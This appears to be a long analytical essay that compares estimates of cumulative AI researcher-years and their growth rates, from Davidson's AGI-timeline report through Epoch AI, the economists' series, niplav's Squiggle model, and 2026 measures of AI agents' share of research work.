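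That seems like a lot. Davidson writes elsewhere in the report that there were no AI researchers and no digital computers before 1940, yet steady 11 percent growth would put 18 of the 96 researcher-years before then. The other 78 would have to fit into the next 16 years, which included the Second World War. Whether they fit depends on how much early work on computing, cybernetics and neural network theory counts as AI.

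If the true figure was 20 researcher-years and the headcounts from 1956 onwards were the same, R would have grown about 3,800-fold between 1956 and 2020 instead of 800-fold. That is about 830 increases of 1 percent instead of 670, so the model would have counted more failed attempts to build AGI. More than 90 percent of the extra increases would have come before 1976. By 2020 the early researcher-years are such a small part of R that its growth rate is almost the same either way.

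A more serious difficulty is that growth may have changed since 1956. In a footnote, Davidson considers a field whose headcount grows by 11 percent a year until 2020 and by 16 percent afterwards. The growth rate of the total, R, rises more slowly, because researchers have already done the equivalent of about 9.6 years of work at the field's 2020 size. R would be growing by about 13 percent a year in 2025 and still by only 15 percent in 2036. Slower past growth also means fewer failures before 2020, which has the opposite effect. Davidson found that the two effects largely offset each other, and advised readers who expect faster growth in future to use the future rate throughout.

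### The reviewers and the case for better data

Open Philanthropy published three academic reviews with the report, one by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, one by the economist Robin Hanson and one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A commenter later quoted criticisms from all three in a discussion of the Future Fund's forecasting prize. The quoted criticisms concern the method, and none mentions researcher growth. Halpern objected to representing the uncertainty with a single probability measure, and Hanson feared that the framework left out too many important details. Hájek and Strasser thought the final probability was too precise for such "imprecise and vague inputs" and recommended a wider range. Their criticism applies well to the growth rate, for which the evidence runs from 3 to 21 percent.

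Hanson also remarked, in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), that readers of less than ideal mathematical papers have to dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. Anyone checking the growth rate in the published report has to do this, because the choice of 11 percent is in the sixth section, the evidence for it is in an appendix, and the steady-state assumption appears only in footnotes.

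Davidson suggested collecting better data in future research, and wrote that the forecast of growth in researcher-years in particular "could be improved". Davidson thought a better forecast could "significantly reduce uncertainty in the bottom line", but considered the chance of success assigned to the first trial more important. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, Davidson added that probabilities at the top of the range for AGI were reasonable only if the inputs to AI research were expected to grow faster than their historical average.

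## 2020 to 2026: researcher series from Epoch AI and growth economists

Between 2020 and 2026, economists and Epoch AI built their own series of AI research effort to estimate how much progress each unit of effort produces. They also need a series for progress, and in the simplest method they divide its growth by the growth of the effort series. As in Davidson's forecast of when AGI might arrive, only the growth of the effort series matters, not its level.

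*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, is the best-known work of this kind. It found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips every two years is more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. The paper counts "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

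Even in farming, where the product has hardly changed, the measured growth in research effort depends on whose work is counted. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reports that research effort for corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold if it includes only the breeding and engineering of better crops, but sixfold if it also includes research on pesticides and fertilisers.

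### The cumulative total inside the growth equation

Epoch AI uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and explains it in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Let A be the efficiency of software, so that A doubles when a program needs half as much computing power for the same result. With r for the headcount, the equation is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × r^λ

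The left side is the rate at which efficiency grows, and θ is a constant. The higher β is, the faster further improvements become harder to find. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because they partly get in each other's way. The ratio λ/β is the "returns to research effort", the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort when both grow steadily.

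None of these authors publishes a cumulative total R, but the equation contains one. Suppose λ is 1, and multiply both sides by A^β. The left side is then the rate of change of A^β/β, and the right side is θ times the headcount. Adding up both sides over time gives

**A^β = βθ × R**

apart from a constant that depends on the efficiency at the start. Efficiency is therefore a power of the number of researcher-years done so far. Under steady growth R and r grow at the same rate, so an author who knows the growth in the headcount does not need the total.

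If λ is below 1, the equation adds up r^λ instead of r. With a λ of 0.7, a year in which 10,000 people work counts 25 times as much as a year in which 100 people work, rather than 100 times as much. In the imaginary field that grows by 10 percent a year for 48 years, the first 24 years contribute 17 percent of the total instead of 9 percent. Allowing for crowding gives more weight to the early decades, for which the data are worst.

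### Counting the authors in a subfield

Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked at Epoch AI, applied this approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. According to What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different people who had published on a topic, using Web of Science and arXiv, and compared it with progress on standard tests. In computer vision, which has 56 such measures of progress, effort rose about tenfold while progress did not speed up. Natural language processing and machine learning on graphs showed the same pattern. A tenfold rise means annual growth of 26 percent if it takes ten years and 12 percent if it takes twenty.

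Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, again counted unique authors, this time in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers. They covered four kinds of software. Two belong to AI: computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The others are SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can be true at once, and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within given limits. They do not state how fast the number of authors grew, but it can be calculated from two figures they give. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every nine months and grew 1.45 times as fast as the number of authors, so the number of authors doubled every 13 months.

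| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in efficiency ÷ growth in authors | Implied growth in authors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 58% |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 8.7% |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 7.5% |

At 89 percent a year, the number of computer vision authors would have grown nearly 600-fold in a decade. The search explains most of this growth, because it included only papers that OpenAlex had labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning", and few papers dealt with deep learning in 2012. Someone who had worked on computer vision since 1995 and took up deep learning in 2014 would appear in the series as a new author. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of a new field often grow much faster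 than broad ones, because they start from a lower base.

Such a rate would badly distort an estimate of R for AI as a whole. Under the steady-growth formula, growth of 89 percent a year implies that all past research amounts to 1.6 years of work by the present number of researchers, while the AI Index's 11.3 percent implies 9.3 years. The series for SAT solvers and linear programming are more plausible measures of the number of researchers, since both subjects were well established by the late 1990s, but SAT solving is only a small part of AI and linear programming lies mostly outside it.

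Like Gagné's count of conference authors, these counts do not adjust for quality or part-time work. This does not distort growth rates if the mix of authors stays the same, but a boom probably brings in a larger share of newcomers.

It is hard to check from the data whether such a series measures the right thing. Erdil and colleagues tried this for the American economy, using Bloom and colleagues' effective number of researchers, which grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014. Researchers and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data held only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

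They found stronger evidence for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024. Effort had a statistically significant effect, but they measured it by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day, which grew by 23 percent a year. The clearest evidence that effort drives progress therefore comes from a series that doesn't count people. The simple method can also be far off. For Stockfish, dividing one growth rate by the other gives returns of 2.4, while fitting the equation to the whole history gives 0.83.

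### An attempt to adjust for quality

In 2014 Sinick and the co-author wanted to weight researcher-years by quality but had no way to calculate the weights. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) developed a method in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They collected the publication records, citations, grants and institutions of the researchers who wrote 49,251 machine-learning papers, and trained a neural network to predict how many citations each paper would receive and how highly ranked its journal or conference would be. The network had to compress all its information about a paper's research team into a single number, which is their estimate of the team's "human capital".

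On papers they had kept out of training, the estimates explained more than 55 percent of the variation in citations and journal rank, four to five times as much as usual measures such as the number of earlier papers. They then applied their human capital estimates to the teams behind 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. Teams with 1 percent more human capital progressed about 0.3 percent faster, and those with 1 percent more computing power about 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster.

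This is the most careful quality adjustment anyone has made for AI researchers, but it does not produce a total. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit, so a team with twice the score is not equivalent to twice as many people. They also scored only the teams behind particular models, not everyone in the field. Citations depend on a topic's popularity as well as merit, so researchers whose topic becomes popular will gain citations even if their work has not improved.

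### Half a century of American computing workers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a much longer labour series, from 1970 to 2022. They compare it with AI papers in the Web of Science and AI patents in the Espacenet patent database. Papers and patents each doubled about every ten years, or 7.2 percent growth a year, well below the 11.3 percent in the AI Index. Computing power doubled about every two years.

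To connect the two rates, they use a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

output = productivity × (computing power)^0.2 × (labour)^0.8

The exponents mean that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more computing power raises it by about 0.2 percent. Douglas and Verstyuk based them on the American research and development industry in 2017, where pay made up about 80 percent of value added, rather than fitting them to the history of AI. In a competitive market, an input's share of income equals its exponent. They argue that the small exponent on computing power explains the gap, since five doublings of computing power, which take ten years, produce only one doubling of papers.

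But this accounts for all the growth in papers and leaves none for labour, which has the larger exponent and was also growing. If the labour series rose by 5 percent a year, the formula would predict growth of about 11 percent a year in papers, which would double every six and a half years rather than every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk's own comparison shows signs of this, with papers and patents mostly above the model's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one, as one would expect if the predicted growth is too fast. They report that the model explains 88 percent of the variation in papers and 93 percent in patents, but almost any two series that rise steadily for 50 years will match about that well.

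The labour series is the number of people in the United States whose occupation is "computer systems analysts and computer scientists". It comes from IPUMS, an archive of census data that keeps occupations comparable over time. The supplement shows the headcount as a graph rather than a table. The headcount grew faster than total American employment, but its growth slowed substantially after 2000.

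This occupation is far broader than AI research. A systems analyst typically plans and maintains an organisation's computer systems, and the category also includes computer scientists in every other specialism. The much narrower official category of computer and information science researchers had only 26,700 people when MIRI's survey cited it, and most of them did not work on AI either. The series also leaves out some AI researchers. It excludes everyone outside the United States, although the papers and patents come from all over the world, and the census may count a professor who studies AI as a teacher.

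Douglas and Verstyuk concede that the category is too broad, but argue that the error is harmless as long as AI researchers remain a constant fraction of it, because the productivity term then accounts for the difference. The fraction has probably not been constant, since the AI Index's count of papers kept rising quickly while growth in the occupation slowed. Douglas and Verstyuk accept that the fraction changed for computing power, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, but they make no similar allowance for researchers.

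They also do not adjust for quality. They defend this by showing that pay in the occupation has stayed above average pay by a steady margin since 1970, which suggests that its workers have not become much more or less skilled relative to other workers. This provides little evidence about AI researchers, who are too few to affect the occupation's average pay.

The labour share of 0.8 is also high compared with other estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues' results for computer vision imply that people account for about 63 to 66 percent of the combined effect of people and computing power. In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, so salaries made up 41 percent of the two combined. AI researchers also seem to give labour less weight. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents estimated how much progress the field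 would have lost over the previous decade if each of five inputs had been halved. They thought that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least, and that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have mattered most. However, suspiciously many answered "0%" or "100%", so some may have misunderstood the question.

### Staff at the leading companies

Epoch AI has not published a headcount for the whole field or a total of researcher-years from 1956 onward. Its overview, *Making sense of AI*, lists databases on chips, the computing power used to train models, investment and data centres. Its closest data to a count of researchers are the staff figures in *AI companies*, a database it launched in September 2025 and still updates.

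The database covers companies that develop their own general-purpose models. Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff in company statements and press reports, and warns that companies do not all count staff the same way. For Google, it counts the staff of Google DeepMind, the main AI division. OpenAI's figure includes many support workers whose counterparts at Google belong to other divisions.

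Growth rates from these counts depend on the source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online analysis, uses Epoch AI's data to calculate that staff grows 1.7-fold each year at OpenAI and 3-fold at Anthropic. Market-research firms often report higher headcounts, without explaining their methods. Using their data, the same analysis calculates annual growth of 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind.

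Even the lowest of these rates, 40 percent a year, is several times the growth in AI papers. One reason is that the companies started very small. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Another reason is that many recruits already worked in AI, so hiring them increased the companies' headcount without adding researchers to the field.

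Many of the staff do no research. In *AI lab job postings*, Epoch AI found that sales and related work had become the largest category of vacancies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Vacancies are only a rough guide to hiring, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. But if sales teams are growing faster than research teams, growth in total staff will overstate growth in research effort.

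The companies are no longer a small part of the field, though. If growth continued at the rates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI would have 7,400 employees in 2027 and Anthropic 14,000. Together they would employ about as many people as the conference authors Gagné counted in 2018.

### Research effort in takeoff models

Forecasters use company staff counts mainly in models of "takeoff", the period in which AI systems would take over AI research and might speed it up. A central question is whether better software could produce still better software in an accelerating loop, without more computing power. In the simplest version of Jones's equation, this happens if the returns to research effort exceed 1.

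In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared two ways of measuring research effort on language models. They first counted OpenAlex papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They describe this as the method of earlier work, although Erdil and colleagues had counted authors. Counting papers gives more weight to productive researchers, which crudely adjusts for quality, but it misses ideas from other parts of AI. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a great deal to computer vision research.

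For their second measure, Ho and Whitfill combined staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They express growth as a continuous rate, so their 0.85 for staff means that headcount grew 2.3-fold each year. This is well above the 1.7-fold growth in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, and also faster than the growth they describe when they say that AI companies "are almost doubling" their headcounts. Computing power grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, and software efficiency at 1.1, or 3-fold. They gave computing power a weight of 0.67 and staff 0.33, based mostly on OpenAI's budget. Total effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and the returns are 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

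That is very close to 1, so the choice of labour series can decide on which side of the line the result falls. Here is the same calculation with other growth rates, and with Douglas and Verstyuk's labour share in place of Ho and Whitfill's:

| Growth in the number of researchers | Returns with a labour share of 0.33 | Returns with a labour share of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year (OpenAI staff, Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 1.17 |
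| 1.7-fold a year (OpenAI staff, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*) | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| 11.3% a year (AI papers, AI Index) | 1.21 | 3.18 |

Replacing the fastest series with the slowest raises the returns by about a quarter with the lower labour share and nearly triples them with the higher one. The last row combines the whole field's researchers with one company's computing power, so it exaggerates the effect. Still, Ho and Whitfill expect including universities to change the returns in the same direction, because researchers and computing power have probably both grown more slowly there. They also give a reason to exclude universities: an idea from outside the large companies may not work at the scale of those companies' models.

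If software cannot improve quickly without more computing power, it matters less whether the returns exceed 1. For that case, Ho and Whitfill multiply the returns by labour's share, which cuts all their estimates by a factor of three and puts them below 1.

Assuming a constant growth rate for effort also implies a total for past effort. If OpenAI's combined input has always grown at a rate of 1.15, and λ is 1, its total past input equals 1 / 1.15 years of input at the present level, or about ten months. The equivalent figure for the whole field is more than nine years. A model based on one company therefore treats nearly all earlier AI research as negligible, even though the company's own work builds on it.

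Davidson's takeoff model of 2023, for Open Philanthropy, adds a penalty for crowding. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forum comment on these models, applies the penalty to a leading company whose labour doubles every year. With the penalty's exponent of 0.7, each doubling raises output as much as if the same employees worked 1.6 times as fast. For the field as a whole, the same exponent would reduce growth of 11.3 percent to 7.8 percent. The comment compares the adjusted 1.6-fold growth in labour with fourfold growth in hardware and a three- to fourfold improvement in algorithms, and notes that the returns to labour depend on how much of the improvement in algorithms came from the hardware.

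In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought also uses a narrower reference group than the whole field: today's leading human AI researchers. It argues that soon after AI systems can do AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. It weighs this increase against diminishing returns, as the easier software improvements run out.

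The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is also about a single company. One of its milestones is when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Three months after publishing the model, one of the forecasters had moved the median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

For all these models, a human headcount is becoming a less complete measure of effort. Epoch AI reported in *Leading AI companies* (October 2026) that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The number of researchers grows far more slowly. If the agents do a substantial part of the work, a researcher-year in 2026 represents more research than one in 2020, and even an accurate headcount would understate how fast effort is growing.

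## 2025 and 2026: an explicit total, and new data to test it

In February 2025, niplav estimated that people had spent between 150,000 and 5.4 million researcher-years on AI since the Dartmouth workshop, with a mean of 1.7 million. The growth economists did not need a cumulative total, and Davidson needed only its growth rate.

It is a contest entry, and none of its inputs has a source. niplav wrote a first version by hand in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges of numbers, and asked the language model Claude Sonnet to suggest improvements. Another AI tool, Squiggle AI, then wrote the final code from niplav's instructions. A language model scored the contest entries and gave this one seven out of ten for robustness, although its comments noted that the growth rates had no sources.

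### The calculation at central values

niplav's total is a forward estimate. For the starting count, the code takes 10 to 12 people at Dartmouth and multiplies them by 4 to 5, which gives between 40 and 60 researchers in 1956. niplav does not explain the multiplier, but it presumably allows for people who worked on AI and did not attend. Davidson assumed ten researchers in that year, about a fifth as many.

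The headcount then grows by 8 to 15 percent a year in normal periods. In the two "AI winters", when funding and interest declined, the yearly change ranges from a 5 percent fall to a 10 percent rise. From 2012, when deep learning began to dominate the field, the headcount grows by 15 to 40 percent a year. The code adds up the yearly headcounts from 1956 to 2025.

Taking the middle of every range gives 49.5 researchers in 1956 and growth rates of 11.5, 2.5 and 27.5 percent. With those values, the code produces the following history:

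| Period | Assumed growth per year | Headcount in the last year | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1973 | 11.5% | 315 | 2,600 |
| 1974–1980 (first winter) | 2.5% | 407 | 2,700 |
| 1981–1986 | 11.5% | 783 | 3,600 |
| 1987–1993 (second winter) | 2.5% | 1,010 | 6,600 |
| 1994–2011 | 11.5% | 11,900 | 99,000 |
| 2012–2025 | 27.5% | 188,000 | 844,000 |
| **Total** | | | **959,000** |

The total is a little under a million researcher-years, just over half of niplav's mean, and 88 percent of it comes from 2012 onwards. Much of the work since 2012 has been on deep learning, so it is weak evidence on niplav's question of whether there is another route to intelligence. The roughly 115,000 researcher-years before 2012 are more relevant, and the code's estimate for that period is wrong.

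### The missing winter

For 1994 to 2011, the code calculates the headcount by applying normal growth to every year since 1980, so it ignores the second winter. At central values, the headcount rises 85 percent in one year, from about 1,010 in 1993 to 1,870 in 1994. From 2012 the code uses a different formula that includes both winters, and the headcount drops from 11,900 to 8,000 as the deep learning boom begins.

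Applying normal growth from the 1993 headcount fixes this. The field then has about 7,200 researchers in 2011 and grows smoothly to 8,000 in 2012. The change removes 39,000 researcher-years, which lowers the overall total by only 4 percent, to about 920,000, but lowers the total before 2012 by a third, from 115,000 to 75,000.

The sudden drop in 2012 keeps the error in the total small. If the code had also left the second winter out of the later formula, every headcount since 2012 would have been 66 percent higher and the total would have been about 1.5 million.

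In one evaluation, the language model that scored the entry gave it nine out of ten for logical consistency, but the machine-written code has other faults, which do not change the total. One built-in test checks that the average headcount was lower in 1975 than in 1973, because of the first AI winter. The test fails, since even 8 percent growth into 1974 followed by a 5 percent fall would leave the field larger than in 1973. niplav had also asked for less uncertainty about the early and most recent years. The code adds a random error that varies by period, but in 2025 its standard deviation is about seven people in a headcount of 188,000. The printed summary takes the lower bound of the starting count from one variable and the upper bound from another, so it gives a range of roughly 42 to 12 researchers.

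### Why the mean is higher

Squiggle treats a range such as "8 to 15 percent" as having a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. It draws a value from each range at random, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. The published mean is the average of these totals.

Because growth compounds, a high draw adds far more to the total than an equally low draw takes away. This table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values, for which the total is 0.96 million:

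| Input | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 1956 | 40 to 60 | 0.77 million | 1.16 million |
| Growth in normal periods | 8% to 15% | 0.24 million | 3.70 million |
| Growth in AI winters | −5% to +10% | 0.41 million | 2.15 million |
| Growth from 2012 | 15% to 40% | 0.44 million | 2.32 million |

For growth in normal periods, the average of the two published bounds is nearly 2 million, about twice the central result. Draws in which several inputs are high at once reach many millions and pull the mean up further. The median is a better summary of a distribution this skewed. niplav does not report the median, but if the distribution is roughly lognormal, as it should be when most of the inputs multiply together, the median is the geometric mean of the bounds, or 900,000.

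Nearly nine tenths of the researcher-years in the table come after 2012, yet the assumption about earlier growth matters most. Each draw uses a single rate for all 44 normal years, so an error of one percentage point compounds 44 times before the modern period starts. If the code drew a new rate for each normal period, high and low draws would partly cancel and the range would be narrower.

### The headcount for 2025

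At central values, niplav's calculation gives a worldwide headcount of 188,000 in 2025. The 90 percent range is roughly 20,000 to 1.3 million, so wide that almost any evidence would fit it. For 2018 the same calculation gives about 34,000, about 50 percent more than the 22,400 conference authors in Gagné's count.

The most careful recent headcount is in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a CSET report by Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), which estimates that 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. The report defines AI development jobs as roles that need specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This includes people who build applications on top of existing models and project managers who contribute directly to the technical work, but not people who only use AI tools.

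To get this figure, they first trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs from the text of job postings. They ran it on 484.6 million American postings from 2010 to early 2026, and it picked out 1.6 million. They then assumed that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs in each occupation as it does of postings. For example, if half of the postings for data scientists are for AI development, they count half of all employed data scientists.

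Both stages could make the result too high. In a test on 108 postings, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs but also wrongly accepted seven of the 63 others. AI jobs made up over 40 percent of that test but only about 0.3 percent of the full data, which leaves far more room for false positives. If the classifier wrongly accepted just one ordinary posting in a thousand, those errors would account for about 480,000 of the 1.6 million. The second stage could overcount because a fast-growing specialism probably has a larger share of vacancies than of existing jobs. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this stage's assumption for AI roles.

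Most of these half a million people are probably not researchers. Data scientists and data engineers are the largest groups, and there are also many vice presidents of engineering and data managers. The definition is still much stricter than CSET's earlier one, which counted whole occupations. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita applied the old definition to the same data and got nearly 28 million people, 54 times as many. niplav's estimate of 188,000 researchers worldwide equals 36 percent of the American AI developers under the new definition. The estimate could be right, but it may be low, because it also has to include researchers in China, Europe and India.

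The latest AI Index has a count closer to research. Stanford HAI used data from the company Zeki, which identifies people outside China by visible output such as papers, data repositories and new models. In 2025 there were 220,520 of these "AI authors and inventors" in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries listed add up to about 523,000. (The similarity to CSET's 519,000 is a coincidence, as one figure covers developers in a single country and the other covers authors and inventors in 21.)

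That count does not include China, but article numbers allow a rough estimate. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles from 2019 to 2024 and American ones to 261,681. If China has as many authors and inventors per article as the United States, it has about 388,000 of them, which would bring the count to about 910,000.

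That is nearly five times niplav's central headcount of 188,000, but authors and inventors are not full-time researchers. The two figures agree if the average person on the list spends about a fifth of the year on AI research. If the average is two fifths, the list represents the equivalent of 364,000 full-time researchers. Without data on how these people spend their time, 188,000 is believable and perhaps somewhat low.

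### Growth since 2012

The growth rate looks less believable than the headcount. Here niplav's central rate stands beside the rates that follow from recent data:

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted worldwide (Stanford HAI) | 2010–2024 | 28.6% |
| niplav's headcount, central value | 2012–2025 | 27.5% |
| AI articles (ETO) | 2017–2022 | 17.2% |
| Attendance at NeurIPS (AI Index) | 2018–2025 | 15.5% |
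| AI publications in computer science (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 8.8% |

Only patents grew as fast as niplav's headcount, and they are a poor proxy for researchers. China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024, up from under 20 percent a decade earlier, so much of the increase may come from changes in Chinese patenting. NeurIPS attendance, which now includes online participants, rose from about 9,600 to 26,380. Total attendance at the conferences the AI Index tracks was 101,120 in 2025.

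The two counts of papers use different definitions. ETO's *The state of global AI research* covers articles with an English title or abstract and leaves out work published only in Chinese. It found about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, and growth of 121 percent between those years. ETO's country shares for 2019 to 2024 imply a total of 1.8 to 1.9 million for that period. At 17.2 percent annual growth, the six-year total would have risen to only 1.65 million, so either growth sped up or the database became more complete.

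Growth also varied widely by country in the later period. Over five years, the number of AI articles increased by 35 percent in the United States (about 6 percent a year), 119 percent in China (about 17 percent a year) and 212 percent in India (about 26 percent a year). An estimate based on American papers alone would miss most of the growth.

Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. These figures do not continue the earlier AI Index series, which had only 88,429 papers in 2018, because the AI Index now uses the OpenAlex database and an automatic classifier, and includes books, dissertations and papers that have not been peer-reviewed. By this count, AI makes up 40.9 percent of computer science publications, compared with 10 to 20 percent in MIRI's survey. The count grew 6.3 percent in the latest year.

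If niplav's central headcount is right, the field had about 10,200 researchers in 2013 and produced ten of these publications per researcher. In 2024 it had 148,000 researchers and produced fewer than two per researcher. Part of this fall could be real, because companies have hired many researchers who seldom publish, and industry contributed to only 11.5 percent of the 2024 publications with a known affiliation. But most papers in the field have several authors, so ten publications per researcher suggests that the 2013 headcount is much too low.

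A lower growth rate from 2012 alone does not solve the problem. If the field had 8,000 researchers in 2012 and grew by 15 percent a year, the bottom of niplav's range, it would reach only 49,000 in 2025, less than a quarter of the number of authors and inventors in the United States alone. The field must therefore have been larger in 2012. If it had 188,000 researchers in 2025 and had grown by 8.8 percent a year, as publications did, it would have had 63,000 in 2012. The total from 2012 to 2025 would then be 1.6 million researcher-years, nearly twice as many as at niplav's central values. The number of researchers probably grew faster than 8.8 percent a year, given how many work in companies, so the correction should be smaller.

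### Research done by AI agents

All these figures include only people. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) began to do a substantial part of the work at the largest AI companies. Anyone continuing a series of researcher-years past 2025 has to decide whether to include that work, and in what units.

One option is to count the hours that agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gives a figure for October of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI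 says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If an agent workday counted the same as a human one, each researcher would count as 6.7 researchers.

But the amount of research an agent does in an hour of running time varies. It may spend the hour waiting for an experiment to finish, complete a task in ten minutes that would take a person all day, or fail. The number of words and symbols that agents produce is an even worse measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much monthly output with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, a far larger increase than research effort could plausibly have seen in those seven months.

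A better measure would be the time a person would have needed for the tasks that agents complete. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Ten three-hour tasks with a 46 percent success rate would therefore count as 13.8 hours of human work, less the time people spent giving instructions and checking the results.

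The success rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex tasks in inference coding, the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Even a perfect count of completed tasks could overstate the gain, because people give cheap agents work they would never have spent time on themselves.

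Another approach is to ask researchers what the agents are worth to them. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each researcher with agents counts as 1.67 researchers without them. This is a quarter of the figure based on running time, though it rests on a hypothetical question.

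Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The company's model Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, so if people did the other 74 percent unaided, the total work would be 1.35 times what they did themselves. The true ratio could be higher, since agents probably helped with the rest, or lower, since people supervised the part Claude led. Claude also supplied some of the ratings.

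The evaluation group METR looked at results instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Converting faster progress into a number of researchers also requires λ, the exponent for crowding in Jones's equation. If λ is 0.7 and extra labour caused the whole increase, progress at 1.9 times the historical rate would take 2.5 times as many researchers.

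| Method | Company and date | Equivalent researchers per human researcher |
|---|---|---|
| People only | any | 1 |
| Share of work led by AI | Anthropic, August 2026 | 1.35 |
| Survey on trading staff for agents | OpenAI, 2026 | 1.67 |
| Speed of progress, with λ at 0.7 | Anthropic, October 2026 | 2.5 |
| Running time of agents | OpenAI, October 2026 | 6.7 |

Extending niplav's central calculation by one year gives about 240,000 human researchers in 2026. If agents everywhere added as much as Anthropic's index suggests, the year would contribute 324,000 researcher-years. OpenAI's ratio of running time would instead give 1.6 million, more than all the human research from 1956 to 2025 in the same calculation. The rest of the field surely uses agents much less than OpenAI does, but even a few heavy users could add more to a total that includes agents than any plausible correction to the early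 decades would.

Adding agents and people together also assumes that one can replace the other. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In the November interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. While that division of labour is still changing, it is safer to record agents' completed work separately from human researcher-years, in hours of human time.

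## The estimates on one scale, and what drives the differences

The end of 2020 is a convenient date for comparing totals because Davidson counted failed attempts at AGI up to then, and most of the available headcounts date from 2017 to 2019. AI agents were also not yet doing a noticeable share of the work, so a researcher-year still meant a year of one person's time.

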